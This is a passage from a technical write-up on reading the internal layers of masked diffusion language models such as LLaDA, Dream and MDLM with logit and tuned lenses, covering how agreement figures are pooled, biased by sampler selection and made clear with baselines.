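A position that is still masked therefore enters the new step as the same mask vector, which contains no record that the previous step nearly settled on "warm". If "warm" reappears, the network has computed it again from the prompt and the committed tokens. Likewise, if a token appears at layer 28 in one step and at layer 24 in the next, the second pass has computed it again in fewer layers.

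Without noise conditioning, the embedding at a still-masked position stays the same between steps. Its hidden states can only change through attention, from positions where the sampler has just replaced a mask with a token. The first layer can pick up some of the difference, and each later layer can add to it. Consistent with this, *CAI-DLLM* found that hidden states changed much less between adjacent steps in early layers than in deep ones across 1,319 GSM8K prompts.

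Zhong and colleagues compared the final hidden states of consecutive steps and found a cosine similarity of roughly 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Each step in their runs adds only two tokens, so consecutive inputs are nearly identical. Similar hidden states are therefore expected even if the model keeps no information from its previous pass. The average also includes the prompt and the committed tokens, whose inputs stay the same. It would be more informative to measure similarity at masked positions alone and compare it with a baseline from unrelated texts.

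They also built a variant that carries hidden states over by letting its first layer attend to the final hidden states of the previous step. With 256 tokens and 256 steps, the variant raised LLaDA-8B-Base from 64.8% to 79.2% on GSM8K, while fine-tuning on the same data without the extra connection reached 71.3%. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning alone gave 83.2% and the variant 83.5%. The discarded states seem to hold something useful for the base model, though this test shows little sign of that for the instruction-tuned model. A readout from this variant can depend on predictions that the sampler never committed, so the surface needs a different interpretation.

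#### Caching

Caching can also carry computation from earlier steps into a new one. Autoregressive models store keys and values, the vectors that later positions read through attention. Reusing them is exact because earlier positions never change. In a masked diffusion language model, a newly committed token can alter the hidden states at every position, so ordinary caching does not apply, as Sedykh and colleagues explain. Approximate methods still reuse old keys and values to save time.

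With such a cache, the hidden states at step 20 may depend partly on what the network computed at step 17, when the text was different. If the program skips some positions, their cells have no new readout. The approximation can also lower accuracy. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, LLaDA-8B-Base solved 60.9% of GSM8K problems without a cache and 52.9% with one, using 128 steps for 256 tokens. Switching caching off is the simplest option when recording a surface. Replaying saved sequences also requires caching to be off, because with a cache the sequence alone does not determine the hidden states.

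### The surfaces of four models

Zhou and colleagues used their method, the Diffusion Logit Lens, to record surfaces for MDLM, SEDD, Dream and LLaDA. They measured agreement with the finished text and pooled all positions.

| | MDLM | SEDD | Dream | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated samples | 200 | 200 | 100 | 64 |
| Denoising steps | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Recorded layers | 13 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
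| Rise in agreement with depth | Gradual | Gradual | Sharp, at layer 22 | Sharp, at layer 26 |
| Entropy over the steps | Falls | Falls | Falls, then rises | Falls |

For MDLM with the full output head, they give these values (their block numbers start at 0, and the steps here start at 1):

| | Block 0 | Block 5 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.02% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Step 65 | 11.3% | 37.9% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
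| Step 128 | 20.9% | 54.9% | 77.4% | 86.9% |

Agreement grows with depth and with the number of steps. At the last step, it rises 34 points from block 0 to block 5, 22.5 from block 5 to block 8, and 9.5 from block 8 to block 11. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no single layer of MDLM determines the token.

In the first row, by contrast, agreement stays just below 4% from block 5 on. MDLM generates text without a prompt, so its input at step 1 is all masks, which contain no information about the text for later layers to use. The best guess at most positions is then a very common token, such as a comma or "the", which would be right a few per cent of the time.

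In Dream and LLaDA, agreement instead appears abruptly, about four fifths of the way through the network. In LLaDA it begins at layer 26, consistent with the informal run on the fox sentence, where coherent predictions began at about layer 25. Zhong and colleagues found the same late pattern in LLaDA with the final normalisation applied, so the pattern does not arise because Zhou and colleagues left out that normalisation for the two large models.

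### Whether size explains the sharp onset

Zhou and colleagues describe the contrast as one between small and large models, but with only two models in each group, the effect of size is hard to separate from the groups' other differences. The small models have 12 layers and share a GPT-2 design and training corpus, and their gradual surfaces were computed with the full, noise-conditioned head. The large models have 28 and 32 layers and differ from the small ones in design, training data and vocabulary. Between 64 and 200 samples per model may be enough for a stable average, since each sample contains many positions, but more samples would not make up for having only four models.

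The spacing of the recorded layers also affects how sharp a rise looks. Zhou and colleagues have 13 rows for a 12-layer model, which covers every layer if one row is the embedding. They have 15 rows for 28 layers and 17 for 32, so they seem to have read every second layer in the large models. An onset recorded at layer 22 could then have occurred at layer 21, and a rise spread over two layers would look like a single jump.

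The depth scale can also make similar models look different. Suppose that predictions become readable over six layers in every model. On a plot scaled to each network's full depth, the rise would look gradual in a 12-layer network, where it takes up half the plot, and sharp in a 32-layer network, where it takes up less than a fifth. Plotting the surfaces against both the number of layers and the fraction of depth would show how much of this contrast remains when the scale changes.

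Agreement can also make a gradual change look sudden, because the top token flips as soon as one score overtakes another. Zhong and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the hidden states of adjacent layers in LLaDA, so most layers make moderate corrections. KL divergence might fall steadily over many layers before agreement jumps.

Layers before a sharp onset can also do necessary work, although the summary by Zhou and colleagues lists only layers from 26 on as contributing in LLaDA. When Zhong and colleagues removed layers 15 to 18, accuracy on their ten problems fell from 70% to 30%, even though the logit lens cannot decode the right token from those layers.

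A better test of depth would compare models that differ only in depth. Sedykh and colleagues have already trained MDLMs with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 blocks, all with the same width and training data. Lens surfaces for these models would show whether the onset sharpens with depth, at least among small models.

### Pooling masked and unmasked positions

At an unmasked position, the network receives the token that the lens is supposed to find. Agreement is therefore usually higher there, and the pooled figure depends on how many such positions there are:

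$$A_{\text{pooled}} = r\,A_{\text{masked}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{unmasked}}$$

where r is the mask ratio. The following example is invented. Agreement stays at 40% for masked positions and 95% for unmasked ones throughout the generation.

| Mask ratio | Masked | Unmasked | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 95% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 95% | 89.5% |

The pooled figure nearly doubles even though the readouts have not improved in either group. On a heat map, the increase would look like a prediction forming over time.

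The MDLM surface must partly reflect this effect. Under the standard linear schedule, about half the positions are masked at step 65 and fewer than 1% at step 128, so the 86.9% in the last row measures almost entirely how well the final layer reproduces tokens already unmasked in the input.

A rough calculation separates the contributions of masked and unmasked positions at step 65. It assumes that agreement at unmasked positions is the same as at step 128. In block 11, the unmasked positions alone would then bring the pooled figure to about 43%. The actual figure is 60.1%, which implies about 33% agreement at masked positions. In block 0, unmasked positions account for 10.5 of the 11.3 points, so nearly all of the rise in that block comes from them. The final layer, however, does seem to predict masked tokens better as the text fills in.

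Pooling also affects conclusions about depth. The gap between blocks 5 and 11 grows from zero at step 1 to 22 points at step 65 and 32 points at step 128, which makes the later layers appear to matter most at the end. Sedykh and colleagues compared a 4-block and a 12-block MDLM at masked positions only and found the largest disagreement in the middle of generation. When they used the small model for 250 of the 1,000 steps, text quality suffered most if those steps came from the second or third quarter of generation. The comparisons differ in other ways too, since the small model was trained separately and does not consist of the large model's first layers.

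Pooled entropy can mislead in the same way. In another invented example, entropy at masked positions falls from 3 nats to 1.5 and then to 1 as the mask ratio goes from 90% to 50% to 10%, while entropy at unmasked positions stays at 2. The average over all positions goes from 2.9 to 1.75 and then up to 1.9, even though entropy rises in neither group.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the V shape in Dream arises instead because inputs with few masks lie outside the model's training distribution. Dream's training does include lightly masked text, but that text is human-written and randomly masked, so text the model generated itself may still fall outside that distribution. Pooling is unlikely to fully explain the V shape, because they also found that agreement at Dream's unmasked positions drops late in generation.

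### Which positions stay masked

Plotting masked positions separately removes the pooling effect, but the set of masked positions still changes from step to step. MDLM unmasks positions at random. LLaDA's sampler commits the most confident predictions first, so the positions still masked late in a generation are those with the least confident predictions.

In another invented example, half the positions are easy and half are hard. From an early step to a later one, the new context raises agreement by ten points in both groups.

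| Masked positions | Early step | Later step, random order | Later step, confident predictions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | None left |
| Hard | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | 40% |

With random order, the average correctly rises by 10 points. With the confidence rule, it falls by 15, even though the readouts improved at every kind of position. A flat or falling curve for LLaDA's masked positions is therefore not evidence that the added context is unhelpful. The block-wise sampler also selects positions by location, since the last masks are always at the right end of the response.

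One remedy is to follow the same positions across denoising steps, for example by taking all positions that the sampler commits in the last quarter of the steps and computing their agreement at every earlier step. This keeps the group constant, but the result applies only to tokens that the sampler commits late.

To cover both easy and hard positions, one can mask random tokens in the finished texts at several mask ratios and run a single pass for each. Comparing this surface with the one from generation estimates the selection effect. The estimate is imperfect because the visible tokens also differ. A confidence rule reveals the easy tokens first, while random masking leaves a mix of easy and hard ones visible.

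Differences in samplers can also affect comparisons between models. In their separate steering experiments, Zhou and colleagues used low-confidence remasking for LLaDA and an entropy rule for Dream, while MDLM unmasks at random. If the lens runs used those samplers too, the masked groups in the three models differ in difficulty even at the same mask ratio. Unmasking in random order in all three models would remove that difference but lower the quality of the text somewhat.

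## Reading masked and already unmasked positions separately

A correct readout at a masked position is a successful prediction from the surrounding text, because the network does not receive the token. At an unmasked position, the token is part of the input, so a correct readout may show only that the layers preserved it.

At the third step of the cat example, LLaDA receives "The cat □ □ milk". A readout of "warm" at the fourth position has to come from the prompt and the visible words. For a readout of "milk" at the fifth, the network may copy the input token or infer from the context that the cat drinks milk. Agreement is the same in both cases, but replacing "milk" with "gravel" in the input distinguishes them. Copying then gives "gravel", while inference from context gives "milk" or some other drink.

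### Outputs that the loss does not train

LLaDA's loss counts only masked positions. For one masked passage, its derivative with respect to the score z of token v at position i is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial z_{i,v}} = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{t}\left(p_{i,v} - \mathbf{1}[v = x_0^i]\right) & \text{if position } i \text{ is masked} \\ 0 & \text{if position } i \text{ is unmasked} \end{cases}$$

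Training raises the score of the true token and lowers the others at masked positions, but the output at unmasked positions does not affect the loss. Instruction tuning increases this difference between masked and unmasked positions because Nie and colleagues mask only response tokens in that phase, so prompt positions serve only as context.

The loss on the output at an unmasked position is zero, but training still shapes the hidden states there in every layer except the last, because masked positions attend to them. The final hidden state gets no training signal because no other position attends to it. An odd readout at an unmasked position therefore doesn't mean that its hidden states are useless to other positions.

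The network can still learn to copy the input token at unmasked positions as a by-product of training. The token's embedding enters the residual stream at the start of the network, and predictions at masked positions depend on the surrounding words, so training favors keeping the token's identity somewhere. But nothing forces the network to keep it in a form that the output head decodes as the same token.

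MDLM copies unmasked tokens directly to its output, which gives each of them probability 1 regardless of the layers' scores. Including these positions in the loss would therefore add only −log 1 = 0 for each one. A lens that applies this copying rule shows 100% agreement at every unmasked position in every layer, even if the hidden states are random noise. The MDLM figures below are lower, so they must come from the raw scores.

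### What LLaDA does with visible tokens

One close relative of LLaDA does learn from every position. *DSL-LLaDA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct for another 1,000 steps, adding varying amounts of random noise to each token's embedding instead of masking tokens. The loss was computed on the network's predictions of the original tokens at all positions.

They then ran a version of the swap test on 100 texts from WikiText-103, replacing some tokens with random ones and running each model once. The table shows the share of replaced tokens that each model's output restored and the share of untouched tokens that it kept.

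| Tokens replaced | LLaDA restores | LLaDA keeps | DSL-LLaDA restores | DSL-LLaDA keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.1% | 90.9% | 64.3% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 5.9% | 89.3% | 48.5% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 87.4% | 21.5% | 98.1% |

The original LLaDA predicted 65.1% of tokens correctly when 30% of the text was masked, but when 10% of tokens were wrong, it restored only 13.1% of them. If it ignored the input token at visible positions and guessed from context, the two rates should be broadly similar. The input token therefore strongly influences the output at its position, most likely because the model copies it, although the restoration rate does not distinguish a copied error from some third token.

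The copying is imperfect, since LLaDA changes about one untouched token in ten. In the fox sentence, for example, the final output replaced the visible word "The" with "_".

Yu and colleagues attribute DSL-LLaDA's improvement to its noisy inputs. As a control, they trained LLaDA for 1,000 more steps with ordinary masking, and it kept 92.0% of untouched tokens at the lowest corruption level, barely more than before. They describe ordinary mask training as predicting the token at every position, which contradicts LLaDA's published loss. If the control had trained the model to reproduce visible tokens, 1,000 steps would probably have brought that figure close to 100%, so the control most likely scored only masked positions. In that case, DSL-LLaDA differs from the control in both the noise and the scoring of every position, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

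DSL-LLaDA is trained to predict which token belongs at a visible position, but LLaDA is not, so its output there is only a by-product of the shared weights. This difference matters in practice when reading visible positions with a lens.

### The split in MDLM

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the finished text separately at masked and unmasked positions for two of their four models. In MDLM, they report agreement above 80% at unmasked positions from block 5 on. At masked positions, agreement in the last block, block 11, rises from 3.6% at the first denoising step to 53.1% at the final step.

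The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the pooled values from the same model. At the final step, pooled agreement is 54.9% in block 5 and 86.9% in block 11. If unmasked positions in block 5 exceed 80%, the mask ratio r must satisfy

$$r > 1 - \frac{54.9}{80} \approx 31\%$$

because even zero agreement at masked positions would otherwise leave the pooled figure too high. In block 11, masked positions have 53.1% agreement, and unmasked ones cannot exceed 100%, so

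$$r \le \frac{100 - 86.9}{100 - 53.1} \approx 28\%$$

No mask ratio meets both conditions. At step 65, with half the positions masked, a pooled value of 37.9% in block 5 allows at most 76% at the unmasked positions, which is still below 80%. The 80% may come from other steps or from a separate run.

Almost every position is visible by the final step, so the pooled agreement at that step nearly equals the agreement at visible tokens. By this estimate, agreement at visible tokens rises gradually across the network, reaching about 55% in block 5 and passing 80% only after block 8. This bears on the claim that visible tokens are "trivially predictable", because the lens misses nearly half or more of them throughout the first half of the network.

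### Whether masked positions show planning

Zhou and colleagues interpret the rise from 3.6% to 53.1% as the model "planning" tokens at positions that are still masked. A plan in the ordinary sense is a decision made early and carried out later. MDLM cannot store such a decision between steps, because only tokens pass from one step to the next.

More context is a simpler explanation, since the input is all masks at the first step and nearly complete text at the last. LLaDA's 65.1% on masked WikiText shows that a model can fill blanks well in human-written text, where its own plans cannot have played a part.

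Agreement with the finished text also rises for a statistical reason. Suppose a sampler commits one token at a time in random order, and its predictions all come from a single consistent distribution over texts. Then, for any masked position i,

$$P(\text{finished text has } v \text{ at } i \mid \text{current text}) = p(v \mid \text{current text})$$

If a model is well calibrated and its current readout gives "warm" a probability of 0.6 at some position, then 60% of the completions from this point will have "warm" there. The expected agreement between the last layer's top token and the completed text is therefore the average probability of the top token. This level of agreement does not require the model to have a plan.

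One can plot the average top probability as a baseline for agreement at masked positions. If the two curves coincide, the readouts are ordinary forecasts. If agreement is clearly higher in the early steps, early guesses somehow make the guessed tokens more likely to be chosen, which would be closer to what "planning" suggests. At the final step, the two must match, apart from sampling error, for any sampler that draws directly from the readout, so the 53.1% mostly measures how certain MDLM is about its last few tokens.

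The baseline suits MDLM, which samples its tokens and unmasks them in random order. It suits LLaDA less well, because a sampler that always takes the top token pushes agreement above the average probability. Agreement and average probability also differ somewhat when several tokens are unmasked per step, because the model predicts them independently.

#### Features at masked positions

Zhou and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence for planning, and it covers all four models. Using their sparse autoencoders, they compared how active the features for topic, sentiment and style were at masked and unmasked positions:

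$$\text{masked fraction} = \frac{\bar{h}^{\text{mask}}}{\bar{h}^{\text{mask}} + \bar{h}^{\text{unmask}}}$$

Each h̄ is the average activation over one group of positions. A feature counts as anticipatory when the fraction is above 0.5. In MDLM, the fraction starts between about 0.55 and 0.80 for topic features, but near 0.10 for sentiment features in layer 5. The results for SEDD look similar but noisier. In LLaDA, topic features are anticipatory in layers 8 to 14 but not in the deeper layers. In Dream, the fraction stays near 0.5 for the first three quarters of the generation.

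A high fraction shows that a feature is active where no token has appeared yet, but not that it carries information about the token to come. A feature that responds partly to the mask symbol would score above 0.5 in any text. Comparing sports texts with business texts at masked positions alone would remove the response to the mask symbol, because it is the same in both. Even a real difference between them could reflect the text's topic rather than the token to come, since a few visible words are often enough to reveal that a text is about sport.

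### Dream's four cases

Because of the logit shift, each of Dream's readouts involves two positions, the one it predicts and the one that supplies the hidden state, and each can be masked or unmasked. The sequence "The cat □ □ milk" contains all four combinations.

| Predicted position | Source of the hidden state | Trained by the loss? | What a match can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" (visible) | "The" (visible) | No | A next-word guess, or information from "cat" itself |
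| Third (masked) | "cat" (visible) | Yes | A guess at an unseen token, much as in next-token prediction |
| Fourth (masked) | Third (masked) | Yes | A guess at an unseen token, from a state that began as a mask |
| "milk" (visible) | Fourth (masked) | No | A guess from context, or information from "milk" itself |

Copying a visible token is harder in Dream than in LLaDA. LLaDA's hidden state at "milk" contains the word from the start, and the layers only have to preserve it. In Dream, the state that predicts "milk" starts as a mask, so attention has to move the word one position to the left. The loss never rewards the network for reproducing a visible token this way. A match at a visible position is therefore more likely to be a guess in Dream than in LLaDA, and a match in Dream's row 0 can't be a copy because that row comes before the first attention layer.

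The mix of cases also changes as the text fills in. With randomly placed masks and a mask ratio of r, the four cases occur in these proportions:

| Mask ratio | Visible from visible | Masked from visible | Masked from masked | Visible from masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 1% | 9% |

Among masked targets, the share with a visible source grows from 10% to 90%. Dream inherited next-word prediction from Qwen2.5, so targets with a visible source may well be easier to predict. If they are, agreement at masked positions will rise during generation even when neither kind of readout improves. Dream's usual samplers do not unmask at random, so researchers should count how many masked targets have a visible source in their own runs.

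Ignoring the second status can also lead to wrong conclusions about interventions. In their theory of steering, Zhou and colleagues reason that changing the hidden state at an unmasked position can affect tokens only through attention, because the token there is already fixed. In Dream, however, the hidden state at "cat" directly produces the prediction for the mask after it.

### Why agreement falls at Dream's visible tokens

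Zhou and colleagues found that agreement at unmasked positions in Dream peaks at 97.6% at step 32 of 64 (counting from 0) and drops to 66.4% at step 63, the last step, where the lens fails to recover about a third of the visible tokens. They do not state which layer these figures describe.

They attribute the drop, like the late rise in Dream's entropy, to inputs unlike those seen in training. *MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for such a mismatch. It points out that training masks tokens at random, whereas generation reveals the most confident predictions first and then freezes them. It also reports that LLaDA sometimes reaches a correct answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. LLaDA's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems was 18.2%, and another 9.8% of problems had a correct answer at one or more of the 256 intermediate steps. With that many steps,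 some of those answers may have been correct by chance.

But LLaDA goes through the same kind of generation without this drop in agreement. Its highest pooled agreement is 100%, and its entropy keeps decreasing. Unfamiliar inputs alone would not explain why only Dream is affected.

#### Selection

The group of unmasked positions grows throughout the generation, so its average can fall without a decline at any single position. With an even schedule, half the response is visible at the start of step 33 and 98.4% at the start of step 64. Suppose the tokens from the first half still match 97.6% of the time at the end. The agreement a needed among the later tokens is then

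$$a = \frac{0.984 \times 66.4 - 0.5 \times 97.6}{0.484} \approx 34\%$$

Agreement in this group may be low because of the order in which tokens were filled in. If the lens runs used Dream's entropy rule, which fills in the most certain positions first, the late tokens are the ones that were hard to predict. When the network predicts a visible token instead of copying it, the prediction will often differ from the token if that token was uncertain when it was filled in. Still, 34% is low for text in which almost all the other words are visible, so this selection effect may explain only part of the drop.

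#### Misalignment and padding

A shift error would normally make agreement very low at both steps, so the 97.6% agreement seems to rule one out, unless the text contains a long run of identical tokens. If a short answer ends with forty end-of-text tokens, a readout that is off by one position still matches almost all of them.

Padding could also raise agreement in a correctly aligned lens, because padding tokens are easy to predict. If Dream has learned to pad short answers, as LLaDA has, and unmasks the padding early, the visible group would be mostly padding at step 33 and would contain many more real words by step 64.

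These explanations predict different results, and none of the tests requires new training.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Agreement falls at tokens committed before step 33, but stays high in human-written text with the same positions masked |
| Selection | Tokens committed before step 33 still match about 98% at step 64, and the errors are among later ones |
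| Padding | The fall shrinks or disappears without end-of-text tokens |
| Misalignment and padding together | Without end-of-text tokens, agreement is very low at both steps |
| Untrained outputs | Human-written text with few masks gives low agreement as well |

Several of these may be true at once. Selection depends on the outputs being untrained, because perfect copying would give 100% for both hard and easy tokens. The comparison with human-written text should use the same length and mask positions, so that only the source of the words differs.

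### What is known for LLaDA and SEDD

Zhou and colleagues do not report token agreement separately for masked and unmasked positions in LLaDA or SEDD. For LLaDA, however, the highest agreement averaged over all positions is 100%, which requires every position to match. At the layer and step where this occurs, LLaDA therefore reproduces its visible tokens essentially perfectly.

That is higher than the roughly 90% it kept in the swap test, but the two tests used different kinds of text. LLaDA wrote the text in the first test, so copying a token and guessing it from context usually give the same answer. The swap test used human-written text corrupted with random words. Agreement at visible positions in a model's own output is therefore a poor measure of copying.

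For SEDD, the pooled maximum is 86% with the full output head. If it occurs at the final step, as in MDLM, nearly all of it comes from visible tokens. But SEDD's definition makes copying the wrong standard. At a visible position, normalising the network's ideal ratios over real tokens gives

$$\frac{p(v \mid \text{other visible tokens})}{\sum_u p(u \mid \text{other visible tokens})} = p(v \mid \text{other visible tokens})$$

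This guess does not depend on the token already there, so a perfect SEDD would often predict something other than an unusual visible word. The masking variant's training loss gives visible positions no weight, however, so a trained network may not come close to this ideal.

### Losing and rebuilding a token

Earlier work examined what happens to a visible token inside a masked language model. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) compared networks with the same architecture trained on translation, left-to-right prediction or masked prediction. They estimated how much information each layer's hidden states retained about the input token. In the masked model, the lower layers took in context and partly lost the token's identity, and the top layers then rebuilt it.

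The training of BERT-era models rewarded rebuilding the input token's identity. BERT's training selects 15% of tokens for prediction, then masks 80% of those, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. The loss covers all the selected tokens, so the network must predict the original token even at some unmasked positions, where nothing marks whether the visible token is the original or a random replacement. LLaDA's training doesn't require predictions at unmasked positions.

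If the finding holds for diffusion models, the identity of a visible token should be strong in the early layers, weaker in the middle and possibly strong again in the final layers. The final rise is uncertain because the loss doesn't require it. A masked position starts without a token identity, so it should show only the rise. In Dream, the state used to read out each target token starts with the identity of the token to its left, so the early layers may preserve that token's identity instead of the target's.

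Existing readouts fit the prediction but cannot confirm it. At layer 5, LLaDA's readouts for "The quick brown fox jumps" were unrelated words, and four of the five tokens reappeared at the output. For MDLM's visible tokens, the readout rises from about 21% in block 0 to 87% in block 11. Either pattern would also appear if the layers kept the token but stored it in directions that the output head cannot decode.

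A probe can test whether the hidden state at a visible position loses the input token's identity or keeps it in a form the lens cannot read. The probe is a linear classifier, trained separately for each layer to predict the input token from the hidden state at visible positions, then tested on new text. If the classifier is nearly perfect at layer 5 while the lens returns unrelated words, the hidden state still encodes the token's identity at that layer. If its accuracy dips in the middle layers and then recovers, Voita and colleagues' pattern holds for diffusion models too. The test texts should include rare words and random replacements, because otherwise the classifier could infer the token from context.

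### What to report

Papers that report an agreement figure should also give a baseline and state which positions the figure covers and whether those positions were masked or already unmasked. They should say whether prompt and end-of-text tokens count, and how many positions are in the average, since few masks remain late in a generation. For Dream, they should give the status of both the predicted position and the position that supplies the hidden state.

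| Baseline | How to compute it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | How often the readout equals the input token at the position that supplied the hidden state, before and after a random swap | Mistaking a preserved input for a prediction |
| Token frequency | Agreement from always guessing the most common token in the same group of positions | Crediting the model for commas and padding |
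| Neighbouring token | Agreement with the tokens one place to the left and right | Errors in the logit shift |

Token frequency is the minimum baseline for masked positions. When the reference is the finished text, the average top probability is a stricter one. The swap is the most informative baseline for visible positions, because copying alone is expected to produce high agreement there. The neighbouring-token check applies to both kinds of position, but works only after runs of identical tokens are removed.

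A complete entry for MDLM's masked positions would state that the raw scores from the full output head at block 11 agree with the finished text at 53.1% of masked positions on the last of 128 steps. It would also give the agreement for the same block when the input is all masks, which is 3.6%.

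## Fitting a tuned lens to a diffusion language model

The logit lens decodes almost nothing coherent from LLaDA before about layer 25. Either the earlier layers contain no prediction, or they contain one in directions the output head cannot decode. A tuned lens can help distinguish these cases because it passes each hidden state through a learned affine map, called a translator, before decoding it.

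Nobody seems to have published a tuned lens for a masked diffusion language model. The design below therefore adapts the method Belrose and colleagues developed for autoregressive models, and its diffusion-specific choices are untested.

### The recipe

The translator is easiest to train as a correction to the hidden state:

$$T_\ell(h) = h + C_\ell h + b_\ell$$

This is the map A_ℓh + b_ℓ with A_ℓ = I + C_ℓ. The matrix C_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ start at zero, so the lens starts out identical to the logit lens. Training then minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final output at the same denoising step:

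$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{L,i}\,\|\,q_{\ell,i}\big)\right]$$

Here p is the model's final output for position i and q is the lens's readout. Training updates only C_ℓ and b_ℓ and leaves the model, including its output head, frozen. One forward pass supplies the hidden states for every layer, but each layer has its own loss and translator.

```
for text in training_texts:
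    r = random mask ratio
    x = text with a share r of its tokens masked
    states, native_logits = frozen_model(x)
    S = indices of the states that predict masked tokens
    target = softmax(native_logits[S])

    for layer in layers:
        h = states[layer][S]
        guess = softmax(output_head(h + C[layer] h + b[layer]))
        loss = mean KL(target, guess)
        update C[layer] and b[layer]
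```

Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, using about 262,000 tokens per step. They decreased the learning rate linearly from 1.0 and clipped gradients to a norm of 1. They also applied a weight decay of 0.001, which in the form above pulls the translator back towards the logit lens. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

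Those 250 steps cover about 66 million tokens, each of which supplies a target in an autoregressive model. In a masked diffusion model, only the masked positions should supply targets, for reasons given below. With mask ratios drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half the tokens are masked on average, so getting the same number of targets takes about 131 million tokens of text.

A trained lens may also work on related models. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general text, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher than for a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a dialogue dataset they found no significant difference. A lens for LLaDA-8B-Base might also transfer to LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Zhong and colleagues found that the similarity between adjacent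 layers follows much the same curve in both models. This is only weak evidence for transfer, because two models can change equally smoothly from layer to layer while using different directions.

### Training on masked positions only

If the loss included every position, copying would dominate it, because a translator could do well at visible positions by extracting the input token from the hidden state. Visible positions also outnumber masked ones in most real inputs. With a 500-token prompt and a 128-token response, about 20% of positions are masked at the first denoising step, and fewer are masked after that.

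Fitting the translator to visible positions would also teach it to imitate outputs that LLaDA's loss does not train. Researchers who want readouts at visible positions should fit a second set of translators for those positions and report results from the two sets separately.

### Sampling the mask ratios

Drawing the mask ratio uniformly matches LLaDA's own training, but it doesn't give each ratio equal influence on the translator. A text with 90% of its tokens masked supplies nine times as many targets as one with 10% masked. If the loss is a plain average over masked positions, the ratios contribute as follows:

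| Mask ratio | Share of texts | Share of masked positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 to 50% | 40% | 24% |
| 50 to 90% | 40% | 56% |
| 90 to 100% | 10% | 19% |

Averaging the loss over all masked positions at once would give heavily masked texts more weight, so the translator would fit them well and nearly finished texts poorly. In an analysis of late denoising steps, one could easily mistake this poor fit for a change in the model. Averaging the loss within each text first, then across texts, removes the imbalance. The factor 1/t in LLaDA's training loss has much the same effect.

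Texts with only one or two masks give noisy averages, so low mask ratios need more texts. At a mask ratio of 100%, more texts add nothing for MDLM, because it generates text without a prompt and every training input of a given length is the same row of masks. LLaDA's inputs at that ratio still differ in their prompts.

### Random masks or real generations

Masking human-written text at random takes little compute, since one forward pass per text is enough for any mask ratio, and the inputs resemble those in the model's training. But a sampler does not leave masks in random places. *MDPO* reports that Dream tends to be more confident about masked tokens near the start of the response, while LLaDA is more confident about those near both ends. If the sampler unmasks the most confident tokens first, Dream's remaining masks therefore gather towards the right, and LLaDA's towards the middle unless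 the sampler works in blocks. A translator fitted to randomly placed masks has seen few long runs of masks at moderate mask ratios.

Training on states from real generations removes this mismatch but yields less information per forward pass. A 64-step generation takes 64 passes, but its inputs are so similar from step to step that they carry far less information than 64 separate texts. It makes more sense to keep four or five widely spaced steps from each of many generations. All steps from one generation must also go in either the training set or the test set, because splitting them would put near-copies of training inputs in the test set.

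A reasonable approach is to train the lens on random masks first, then measure its KL divergence on held-out generations at matching mask ratios. If the divergence is about as low as on held-out random masks, this lens is good enough. Otherwise, the training data should include generated states from the same sampler that the analysis will use.

### The target

Belrose and colleagues used the model's own output distribution as the target so that training would not reward the translator for learning more than the model has learned. For a diffusion model, the obvious alternative is the token in the finished text, since the sampler often commits that token many steps later.

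The two targets lead to the same translator if the finished token is a random draw from the current output p, as it is for a self-consistent sampler that fills one position at a time in random order. The expected loss on finished tokens is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[-\log q(v)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the translator, so the same translator minimizes both the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. Using finished tokens as targets only adds noise, because each token is a single draw rather than the whole distribution that the model outputs.

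LLaDA's usual sampler breaks this equality because it picks the most probable token and fills in the most confident positions first. A translator trained on finished text would learn these effects, so its readouts could predict that text better than the model's own output at that step.

Something similar happens in autoregressive models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six language models with letter sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose true next-letter probabilities are known. They then trained tuned lenses on those probabilities instead of the models' outputs. For most combinations of process and model, the lenses came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did, so the hidden states contained usable information that the output did not fully reflect. However,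 a lens trained this way no longer describes how the model's prediction forms.

To study layers, the right target for the lens is therefore the model's output at the same denoising step. A lens trained on finished text learns to forecast that text, so its results should be labeled as forecasts.

### Selecting states in Dream

Because of Dream's logit shift, training must use the states one place to the left of each mask. In the input "The cat □ □ milk", the masks are at positions 3 and 4, so training must use the states at positions 2 and 3. Code written for LLaDA would select positions 3 and 4, which would omit the prediction for the first mask and include the one for "milk", which is visible.

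With half the tokens masked at random, this mistake fills about half the training set with predictions of visible tokens. The loss doesn't reveal it, because the states and the native logits still match. A simple safeguard is to check that every predicted position has the mask symbol as its input token.

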